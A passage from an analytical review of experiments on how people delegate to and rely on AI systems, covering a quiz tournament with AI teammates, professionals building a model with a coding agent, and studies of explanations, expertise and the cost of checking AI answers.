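The radiologists and medical students who got advice from GPT-4 could follow or ignore it, but they couldn't let GPT-4 answer for them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experienced quiz players who made both kinds of decision. On some questions the players delegated, letting AI teammates answer without seeing the answer first. On others they read the AI's answer, its confidence and its explanation before deciding whether to rely on it.

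### How the quiz worked

The 23 players had competed in quizzes for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams, which played 24 games in two tournaments in June 2025, one in person and one online. Each team picked two AI teammates at a time from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built these teammates from language models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have since surpassed. The AI teammates' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew them only by nicknames, such as "Magicarp", and had to find out during play how good each one was.

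The games alternated between two kinds of question:

- In a tossup, a moderator reads out clues that get easier, and any player, human or AI, can buzz in and answer. A correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong one before the end of the question costs 5 and shuts the whole team out of that question.
- In a bonus, the team that won the tossup gets three linked questions worth 10 points each. The humans first agree on a guess without help. They then see both AI teammates' answers, with confidence scores and written explanations, and give a final answer.

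Tossups measure delegation, because an AI teammate answers on the team's behalf unless the humans mute it. They can mute it at the start or between questions, and it then stays muted for the rest of the game. Bonuses measure reliance, because the humans commit to a guess first, so the researchers can see when the team changes its answer.

Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions, but the 387 are answers to tossups, and teams muted an AI only about 150 times. Leaving an AI on requires no action, so some of the delegation in the quiz may just be inattention. The estate agents, by contrast, had to choose to hand over each apartment.

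### Letting the AI answer unseen

Teams muted an AI mainly because it had recently been getting answers wrong. They also muted AIs more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points from tossups than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. Teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and every AI answer in advance.

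This result is better than the one Fügener and colleagues got when they let people delegate classifying photographs. This may be because the quiz players judged an AI's overall performance from a record everyone could see, while the people classifying photographs had to judge their own chances of getting each one right.

The players' timing was poor, though. They muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time, too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average. Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too soon, but this doesn't fit their other figures, which allow an average of at most about 1.8 questions too soon, even if every late muting was only just late.

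A team could mute an AI and still trust its knowledge, because wrong answers lose points on tossups but not on bonuses. If an AI answers 60% of tossups correctly, a team that leaves it on earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 points per question. The team would earn 6 if it muted the AI, won 60% of the same questions and stayed silent on the rest. On a bonus, the same AI is well worth consulting because a wrong answer loses no points. Muted AIs still gave suggestions on bonuses, so a team could sensibly refuse to delegate tossups to an AI and still follow its advice on bonuses.

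Teams had read an AI's explanations on earlier bonuses, but nobody saw its reasons before it answered a tossup, so explanations could have affected muting only indirectly. The researchers didn't test whether those earlier explanations made teams more or less willing to leave the AI on.

### Adopting an answer after seeing it

On the bonus questions, the humans did better with the AIs than either did alone:

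| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans' first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, known only in hindsight | 77.6% |
| Humans after seeing both AIs | 81.7% |

Teams rarely made either kind of reliance error. When their first guess was wrong and an AI had the right answer, they kept their guess 3.9% of the time. When their first guess was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. The researchers' formula for the first error leaves out teams that switched from one wrong answer to another, so it understates how often teams missed a correct suggestion.

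These rates are also less precise than they look. They come from 998 cases in which the team was wrong at first and 666 in which it was right. That makes 1,664 cases, but the study had only 1,440 decisions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The rates are low partly because the players often had no answer of their own, or no confidence in it. This happened on about half of the questions, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Teams that were confident but wrong ignored a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure and wrong.

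Teams were most likely to reject a correct AI answer when the other AI shared their mistake. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The figure comes from only 31 cases, but the 20 in which teams kept the wrong answer make up about half of all the correct answers they rejected.

Still, it usually makes sense for a team to keep its answer when one AI agrees and the other disagrees. The paper's counts imply at least 183 cases in which the AIs split this way and the team was correct, so teams in this position were right roughly six times out of seven.

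The evidence on expertise is thin. Gor and colleagues write that highly skilled teams were especially prone to confirmation bias because expertise makes people overconfident, but they report in an appendix that highly skilled players were better calibrated than less skilled ones. The study had only nine teams, too few to resolve the question, and all the players were experienced.

### The 12% figure

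Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching (giving up a wrong answer for a right one) by 12%. These explanations point to a clue that the moderator has read out, so players can check them against the question.

The researchers give the 12% figure three times but never report a significance test or the switching rates behind it, so it could be a relative change or a change in percentage points. If teams switched 60% of the time without such evidence, a relative increase of 12% would bring them to about 67%, and an increase of 12 points to 72%. The tournament data are public, so other researchers could work out which it is.

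Under either reading, the figure doesn't show that the evidence caused players to switch. Every bonus answer came with an explanation, so the study had no condition without explanations for comparison. The AIs also wrote the explanations, and an AI that understood a question was probably more likely both to cite the right clue and to give the right answer. Players may then have switched because they recognised the answer, which is easier than recalling it.

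One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what teams relied on when they changed their answers. Of 682 such decisions, about 375 followed an answer both AIs gave, about 230 were based on the players' own knowledge, and only about 30 on an explanation. Explanations that players didn't mention may also have influenced them.

The features that attracted players were also mostly poor guides to accuracy. The presence of quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which of two explanations players would choose, but it was only a weak sign that the answer was right. An AI can add quotation marks to any argument, and the rationales at MIT Solve had already influenced people's choices without visibly improving them. Citing evidence was one of the few features linked to both correct answers and players' choices, although GPT-4o, not a person, rated how well each explanation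 cited evidence.

### Professionals building a model with an AI agent

A quiz player can often tell at a glance that an answer is right. AI agents carry out work in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting it. Their work is harder to check because they make dozens of choices along the way.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with GitHub Copilot, an AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The group included five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they thought aloud as they worked.

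The study by Ma and colleagues is small and observational. They did not randomise explanations or assign people to delegate more or less, and they describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

The data for the task didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to create a substitute label. Without guidance, the agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label people who worked late as likely leavers, then train a model to predict leaving from late work. Such a model seems to be over 90% accurate, but it has only learned the agent's own rule, a problem data scientists call label leakage.

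The researchers measured domain expertise with 28 questions about seven data-science skills, covering years of experience, confidence, and how often people used each skill with and without AI. They split the group at the widest gap in the scores, which gave 8 experts and 12 novices. The novices were new to data science but not to their own jobs, and several were senior designers or engineers. All the answers were self-ratings, so an overconfident participant could have been counted as an expert.

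### Stated and observed delegation

Before the session, participants rated the role that AI agents can play in their work on a scale from 1, where the agent works alone, to 5, where it needs constant human involvement. Two researchers then used the same scale to rate how each person had worked. They gave the same rating for only half of participants, but their ratings never differed by more than one level, and they settled the differences by discussion.

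On average, novices had stated a level of human involvement 1.08 points higher than the researchers observed. Seven of the twelve novices overstated their involvement and none understated it. Among experts, the average gap was close to zero (−0.12), but this was partly because their errors offset each other, as three overstated their involvement and five understated it.

One designer had described his work with AI as human-led. During the session he sent two prompts. In one he pasted the whole brief and asked for a plan, and in the other he asked whether the result met the requirements. He completed everything in the brief, but afterwards he couldn't explain how the model worked.

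Ma and colleagues describe the novices as overclaiming, which may be unfair because the question was about their usual work. A designer may well lead the AI when designing an app and follow it when analysing data. The gap would then reflect people keeping less control on unfamiliar tasks rather than misjudging themselves. Either way, a survey in which people say they want to keep oversight, like the American one described earlier, may not predict what they do outside their own field.

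People's actions were more closely related to the results than their earlier statements were. Those who delegated more produced more complete work but understood it less. On a scale from −1 to 1, human involvement had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding.

Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. The researchers tested understanding with five questions about the model but skipped any about steps a participant hadn't reached, so participants who had built little had less to explain. The time limit also forced participants to choose between finishing and understanding, and a longer deadline might make this trade-off less severe.

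The paper's abstract also states that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. But its results section reports no significant link between observed delegation and validity, so the claim needs more evidence.

### What the experts kept for themselves

Ma and colleagues list which participants used each way of working. Sorting that list by expertise gives these numbers:

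| Stage | What participants did | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | pasted in the brief | 3 | 6 |
| Planning | asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 |
| Planning | explored the data and broke down the task | 4 | 1 |
| Building | left the method to the agent | 3 | 10 |
| Building | steered the method | 5 | 1 |
| Building | refused to build | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewing | reviewed the surface only | 3 | 6 |
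| Reviewing | asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewing | criticised the work and redirected the agent | 4 | 0 |

Of the eight experts, four kept control of both the method and the review. Three kept control of neither and worked much like the typical novice. The eighth steered the method but reviewed it only by asking questions.

None of the 20 participants left the method to the agent and then reviewed the result critically. Many people picture human oversight this way, with the AI doing the work and an expert checking it. The sample was too small, and the half-hour sessions too short, to show that this never happens. But the four experts who reviewed critically had finished only 16% of the required output on average, so they must mostly have been criticising plans and early steps as part of choosing the method.

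Experts understood their work better on average, scoring 51% compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. Ma and colleagues describe the low-scoring experts as very hands-off, and knowing data science evidently didn't help them understand work they hadn't followed. One of them gave the work to three further agents and ran out of time before he could look at the result.

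Expertise also did not reliably protect participants from label leakage. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices produced one with leakage, and none of those 11 noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it.

Reviewing was hard even without an agent to keep up with. In a separate exercise without AI, participants checked a plan and a finished analysis, both containing errors planted by the researchers. They caught mistakes they could see in the text but missed one that required comparing the text with the evidence. Seventy percent spotted that the analysis wrongly left out employees who hadn't adopted the software it was about, but no one noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when the number, −0.005, showed practically none.

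### Explanations for agents that carry out long tasks

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents have more discretion than older automated systems because they interpret vague instructions instead of following fixed procedures. Someone who delegates the valuation of a flat hands over a single estimate, but delegating an analysis also hands over the choice of what to measure. An explanation of the final result may not mention that choice.

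The brief in Ma and colleagues' study required a global explanation, a list of how important each input was to the model. In a model with label leakage, the list would show the factors the agent had used to invent the leavers, such as late work. It would describe the model accurately, and it would look sensible because the agent would have picked factors that people associate with leaving. A manager whose beliefs matched the list might trust the model more, even though the model had learned nothing about who leaves. To catch the error, she would need to know how the agent had compensated for the missing data.

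Participants could ask the agent about such choices, but novices got little from the answers. One designer spent the session asking what the concepts meant, built almost nothing, and afterwards couldn't recall the details. Two others read most of what the agent wrote, but their work scored only 38% for validity. One of them said she "cannot really pick out issues". These are individual cases, and the same people might have done worse without the answers.

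Neither study can show whether explanations make people delegate more to agents, because neither had a comparison group without explanations. Half an hour is also too short to show how people oversee an agent that works for days. They might check less as its output grows, or they might learn where it tends to make mistakes, as the quiz players did with their AI teammates.

An online study by Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, varied what people could inspect, though its 56 participants were mostly engineering and computing students. Each saw answers to questions about seven short videos. All believed the answers came from an AI, but the researchers gave 27 participants the known correct answers instead. After each answer, participants chose whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar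 video, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. They chose to verify in 59% of the 392 cases and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating, they chose to verify more often (37 cases) than to delegate fully (27 cases).

Some participants also got an editable graph of the objects and actions behind each answer, and they were more willing to delegate. The graph multiplied the estimated odds of choosing a higher level of delegation by 81, but this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 21 to 313). The website assigned people to the smallest groups first rather than at random, and Chiatti and colleagues treat comparisons between the groups as exploratory. They also recorded only what people intended to do, which may differ from what people actually do. The novices in Ma and colleagues' study, for example, kept less control than their own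 ratings implied.

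## Delegation, expertise and the cost of checking in other experiments

In most delegation experiments so far, people decided about one case at a time. A website moderator with thousands of comments to review can't do that, so she needs rules, set in advance, for which comments to leave to an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people write such rules.

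### Deciding in advance what to delegate

The researchers asked 240 workers on Mechanical Turk to act as moderators and choose at least ten keywords each. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of the moderator's keywords and the AI classified it as toxic. A good keyword therefore picks out comments on which the AI can be trusted. Some insults worked well, and so did the word "you" on Wikipedia, because the AI was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

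Half of the participants worked with comments from Wikipedia, the site whose comments the AI had learned from. The other half worked with comments from Reddit, where the AI was much less accurate. Within each half, participants got one of four versions of the tool:

- no AI, so that the system reported every comment containing a keyword
- the AI's classifications (the black-box condition)
- the classifications, with the words the AI had relied on highlighted in each comment it considered toxic (a local explanation)
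- all of this plus a list of the 15 words the AI relied on most often (a global explanation)

Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. On both sites, the AI was more precise with participants' keywords than without them. On Wikipedia, the combination was also more precise than the keywords alone. But neither kind of explanation significantly improved precision, and on Reddit, people who saw the list of words had significantly lower precision than those in the black-box condition.

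That last result appeared only when the researchers combined all the comments that a person's keywords had caught, not when they averaged the precision of the individual keywords. The two measures can differ because one common, imprecise keyword can lower the precision of the whole set, even if the other keywords are precise. Suppose one keyword catches 50 comments, 90% of them correctly, and another catches 950, 50% of them correctly. The keywords' average precision is 70%, but only 520 of the 1,000 comments, or 52%, were caught correctly.

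The list probably encouraged people to choose such words, because it showed which words the AI used often without showing how well it used them. For most words on the Wikipedia list, the AI was more precise than usual on comments containing the word. On the Reddit list, this was true of only six of the 15 words. One very common swear word was on both lists, although Reddit users often put it in harmless comments. People who saw the list also found keywords faster than those in the black-box condition, and more of their keywords were on the list, so they may have copied words without testing them properly.

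The explanations were accurate, since the researchers had built the AI to use only the highlighted words. People delegated worse because they used a description of how the AI made decisions to judge which cases it would get right.

The experiment can't show whether explanations make people delegate more, because everyone had to choose ten keywords however little they trusted the AI. Also, only 19 of the 234 people in the analysis said they knew a lot about content moderation, and experienced moderators might have been more careful with the list. Current AI models would probably make fewer mistakes on Reddit than this one, but a list of the words they use most would still not show where those mistakes are.

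### Information about the task and about the AI

If people need to know where an AI is accurate, researchers could tell them. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer and colleagues asked 240 people to predict other people's incomes and let them delegate individual predictions to an AI. Some participants saw facts about the data, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. Some saw how accurate the AI was for people with a given characteristic, and others saw both.

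Seeing the facts about the data made participants delegate less, and seeing the AI's accuracy made them delegate more. Neither alone significantly improved the joint performance of people and AI, but the two together did.

The rule for when to delegate suggests why. A person has to compare the accuracy she expects from the AI with the accuracy she expects from herself, so knowing only one can mislead her. Suppose that 85% of people in one occupation earn less than $50,000, and 55% in another. If she always guesses "less", she is right 85% of the time for the first occupation and 55% for the second. The AI is right 80% of the time for the first and 75% for the second. If she sees only the AI's figures and delegates the occupation where it is more accurate, she delegates the first and keeps the second. If the two groups are equally large, she is then right 67.5% of the time overall. With both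 sets of figures, she would do the opposite and be right 80% of the time.

*Enhancing AI Use* also found that two pieces of information worked when one did not. The paper argues that the AI's stated certainty gives people an expectation about a particular case, and the outcome then shows them whether that expectation was right.

None of this information explains how the AI reaches its outputs. A SHAP plot does, but it doesn't show how accurate the AI or the user is, so an estate agent who sees one still has to guess both.

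### When an answer is easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's advice. A person who delegates before seeing an answer has no advice to check and can only judge the AI in general.

Fok and Weld's main example resembles an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. The user has to decide whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also marks a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

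A user can confirm a "yes" answer by checking that the path the AI marked is valid. If that path runs through a wall, "yes" may still be right, since the maze may have another path that works. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to mark, so the user has to search the maze herself to check the answer.

Whether she will bother to check depends on what checking costs. Suppose that a correct answer is worth *r* to her, that the AI is right with probability *A*, that solving the maze costs her *s* in time and effort, and that checking the AI's answer costs *v*. To keep things simple, suppose also that she never makes a mistake when she solves or checks. Her options are then worth:

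- accepting the AI's answer: Ar
- solving the maze herself: r − s
- checking the answer, and solving the maze if it is wrong: r − v − (1 − A)s

Checking beats accepting if v is less than (1 − A)(r − s), and it beats solving the maze from scratch if v is less than As. Without an explanation, she can check the answer only by solving the maze. In this invented example, solving costs €0.40 and an explanation reduces the cost of checking to €0.05:

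| AI's accuracy | Value of a correct answer | Accept | Solve alone | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €1 | €0.80 | €0.60 | €0.87 | check |
| 95% | €1 | €0.95 | €0.60 | €0.93 | accept |
| 95% | €5 | €4.75 | €4.60 | €4.93 | check |

The explanation makes checking worthwhile in the first row but not in the second, where the AI errs so rarely that looking for its mistakes isn't worth five cents. Similarly, the worker in Athey and colleagues' model puts in less effort as the AI improves. In the third row, higher stakes make checking worthwhile again. An explanation that reduced overreliance in an experiment with a mediocre AI might therefore have no effect with a better one, unless the stakes were high.

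In the second row, the user follows the AI even when it is wrong, though she would have found the right answer by herself. Fok and Weld distinguish between grading reliance by its outcome and by the user's strategy. By outcome, she relied too much on the AI each time it was wrong, but her strategy was reasonable given the effort that checking would have taken. Her employer may disagree, because an employer who pays for mistakes but not for extra effort would want her to check every answer.

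### How well the evidence fits

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments in which an AI gave people advice and explained it. They ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone, an outcome researchers call complementary performance.

| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Results | Team did better than both | Team did better, but also without explanations | Team did not do better |
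|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Most of the 24 explanations showed how much each input contributed to a prediction, for example about apartment prices, loans or reoffending. The five that people could check included passages that supported answers to factual questions and marked paths through mazes.

The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed checking, after other researchers had reported the results. Somebody who didn't know the results might have classified the explanations differently. The split may also reflect the tasks more than the explanations. People can find the answer to a maze or a factual question in front of them, but they can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld accept this, and conclude that most tasks don't allow easy checking with any kind of explanation.

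Complementary performance is also a hard standard to meet. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, an explanation that raises their joint accuracy from 75% to 85% is useful but would count as a failure on this list. The list ends in 2023. The later experiment with heat maps on circuit boards fits its pattern, because factory workers could see whether a highlighted component was missing.

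On this account, it hardly matters whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. A path marked through a maze proves that the maze has an exit, even if the AI found the answer another way. A faithful description of a model's reasoning may not help someone make a single decision, though Fok and Weld think it may still help people who debug or audit the model. This is a problem for transparency rules meant to serve both groups, because an explanation designed for an auditor may be useless to someone deciding whether to approve an output.

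### Where expertise comes in

Fok and Weld write that whether people can check an answer depends partly on who they are. In the calculation above, expertise can lower the cost of checking, for example because a doctor knows what a highlighted shadow means. Suppose checking the same explanation takes €0.05 worth of effort for an expert and €0.30 for a layperson, and everything else is as in the first row of the table. Checking is then worth €0.62 to the layperson and accepting is worth €0.80, so she accepts, while the expert checks.

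Expertise also lowers the cost of doing the task alone. If an expert could solve the maze at a cost of €0.05, solving it herself would be worth €0.95 to her, more than checking the AI's answer (€0.94) or accepting it unchecked (€0.80). She would ignore the AI even if she trusted it and understood the explanation. Low reliance among experts can therefore mean either that they recognized bad advice or that they didn't need advice.

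*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 studies that tested explanations on users. It found that researchers had paid relatively little attention to differences between users, and that domain expertise was the difference they examined most often.

Mao and Benbasat published the first experiment of this kind in 2001, using knowledge-based systems, and found that what people already knew affected their demand for explanations. Wang and Yin (2021) argued that people need domain knowledge to understand explanations at all. Their participants predicted reoffending and forest cover. According to Fok and Weld's list, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone on either task. Most people probably know more about crime than about forests, so the study seems to compare a familiar task with an unfamiliar one rather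 than experts with novices on the same task.

Lee and Chew (2023) compared experts with laypeople. According to Reinhard and colleagues, laypeople tended to rely too much on the AI's advice. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion, reduced overreliance in both groups. Such explanations may make bad advice easier to spot. For example, even a layperson may notice a problem if an irrelevant detail would change the AI's diagnosis.

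This does not necessarily conflict with the result that knowledgeable estate agents generally delegated more when they got explanations. Experts could follow bad advice less often and still delegate more decisions to an AI that is better than they are. A finding that experts "rely less" is hard to interpret without knowing how good the advice was and whether the experts could see it before deciding.

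In another experiment in the review, by Yang and colleagues (2020), non-experts were more confident in their decisions than experts.

### Trust and responsibility as competing effects

An explanation that doesn't help people check an answer may still change how they see the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Decision Support Systems, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose that it does so in opposing ways.

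In March 2025, 200 people recruited through Prolific decided whether each of twelve cars was priced above or below $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with SHAP values explaining it. The AI was 98% accurate in tests, but the researchers altered some of the data it received so that it was right about only half of the cars. Participants got no feedback. At the end, they rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

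On average, people changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and about 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

According to Matschak and colleagues, explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and transparency then had several effects on harmful changes. Its direct effect was to reduce them, which the researchers attribute to closer scrutiny. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and both of these went with more harmful changes. The estimates add up as follows:

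−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = 0.173

The first figure is the direct effect, the first pair of brackets is the effect through trust, and the second pair is the effect through responsibility. The total is positive, so people who saw the AI as more transparent abandoned slightly more right answers overall.

The idea is plausible, but this experiment provides only weak evidence for it. The researchers randomised only the explanations. The correlations they report imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes over twelve cars than people without, and about 0.1 more helpful ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The explanations clearly raised perceived transparency, but their correlations with trust and responsibility were only about 0.1, which could also be due to chance in a sample of 200 people.

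The rest of the account therefore depends on links between people's ratings and their behaviour, and the behaviour could have shaped the ratings. Participants rated the AI after they had finished, so someone who had often followed it might have called it competent to justify having done so. The "direct" reduction in harmful changes is also fragile, because it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for trust and responsibility. Without that adjustment, perceived transparency was associated with slightly more harmful changes (a correlation of 0.139). Ratings of transparency and trust were so closely correlated (0.774) that their effects are hard to separate.

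In the same paper, transparency had almost the same total effect on helpful changes (0.174) as on harmful ones (0.173). The two outcomes differed only in whether trust and responsibility accounted for the effect. The paper concludes that transparency promotes reliance more readily than it helps people correct their mistakes. A simpler reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

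Matschak and colleagues suggest that reliance could turn into delegation over time. If people repeatedly experience an AI as transparent and competent, they may stop examining its individual answers and hand over whole tasks. This would connect the experiments on advice with those on delegation, but the experiment couldn't test it because it used only twelve cars and gave participants no feedback. Matschak and colleagues also propose safeguards against the shift in responsibility, such as reminding users that the final decision is theirs or making them justify giving up their first answer. The experiment tested neither of these.

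### What reviews of many experiments can add

Reinhard and colleagues searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction for work published between 2000 and 2025. Most of the experiments that measured acceptance of an AI's advice found that explanations increased it. Results on performance conflicted. Some researchers found that explanations helped people understand the AI and rely on it appropriately. Others found no improvement or a decline, and attributed this to too much information, confirmation bias or the influence of what people saw first.

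Even the finding on acceptance has exceptions. Two studies in the review found that people relied too much on an AI when they got no explanation. In a 2025 comparison of individuals and groups, a lack of explanations again tended to increase overreliance.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found mixed results. Spitzer and colleagues cite it as showing that explanations often don't improve decisions. The later review's findings are consistent with this, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect because it sorts and describes results instead of pooling them.

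The studies that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed also share weaknesses. Most took place online, and many used mock-ups or hidden human operators instead of a working AI. Few measured how well people did the task or whether they noticed the AI's errors. The review leaves the long-term effects of explanations on delegation to future research, so its result on acceptance is mainly about advice.

A more precise average would not settle the matter either. Suppose that 40 large experiments measure how much explanations change reliance, and that the effects average +2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8 points between experiments. Two ranges then describe the results:

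- The 95% confidence interval for the average is 2 ± 1.96 × 8/√40, or about −0.5 to 4.5 points.
- The range in which 95% of new experiments should fall is 2 ± 1.96 × 8 × √(1 + 1/40), or about −14 to 18 points.

The second range shows that explanations can have a large effect in either direction, while the first range alone would suggest that they hardly matter. Adding more experiments narrows the first range but hardly changes the second, because the effects themselves differ between experiments.

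If we count the 7.4-point rise in overriding among Chan's participants as a fall in reliance and average it with the 13-point rise in delegation among estate agents, we get an increase of 2.8 points. This average describes neither group, and it combines delegating decisions with following advice.

The same can happen within one experiment. If explanations raise delegation by 20 points among people whose beliefs they match and lower it by 20 points among an equal number whose beliefs they contradict, the average effect will be zero. Researchers can find the difference only if they measured beliefs beforehand.

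Reviewers can try to explain the variation by comparing studies of experts with studies of laypeople, but those studies usually differ in other ways too, including the task, the AI's accuracy and whether people could check the explanation. If professionals usually got explanations that were easy to check, reviewers might credit their expertise for a benefit that came from the explanations. Senoner and colleagues avoided this problem by giving factory workers and untrained people the same circuit boards.
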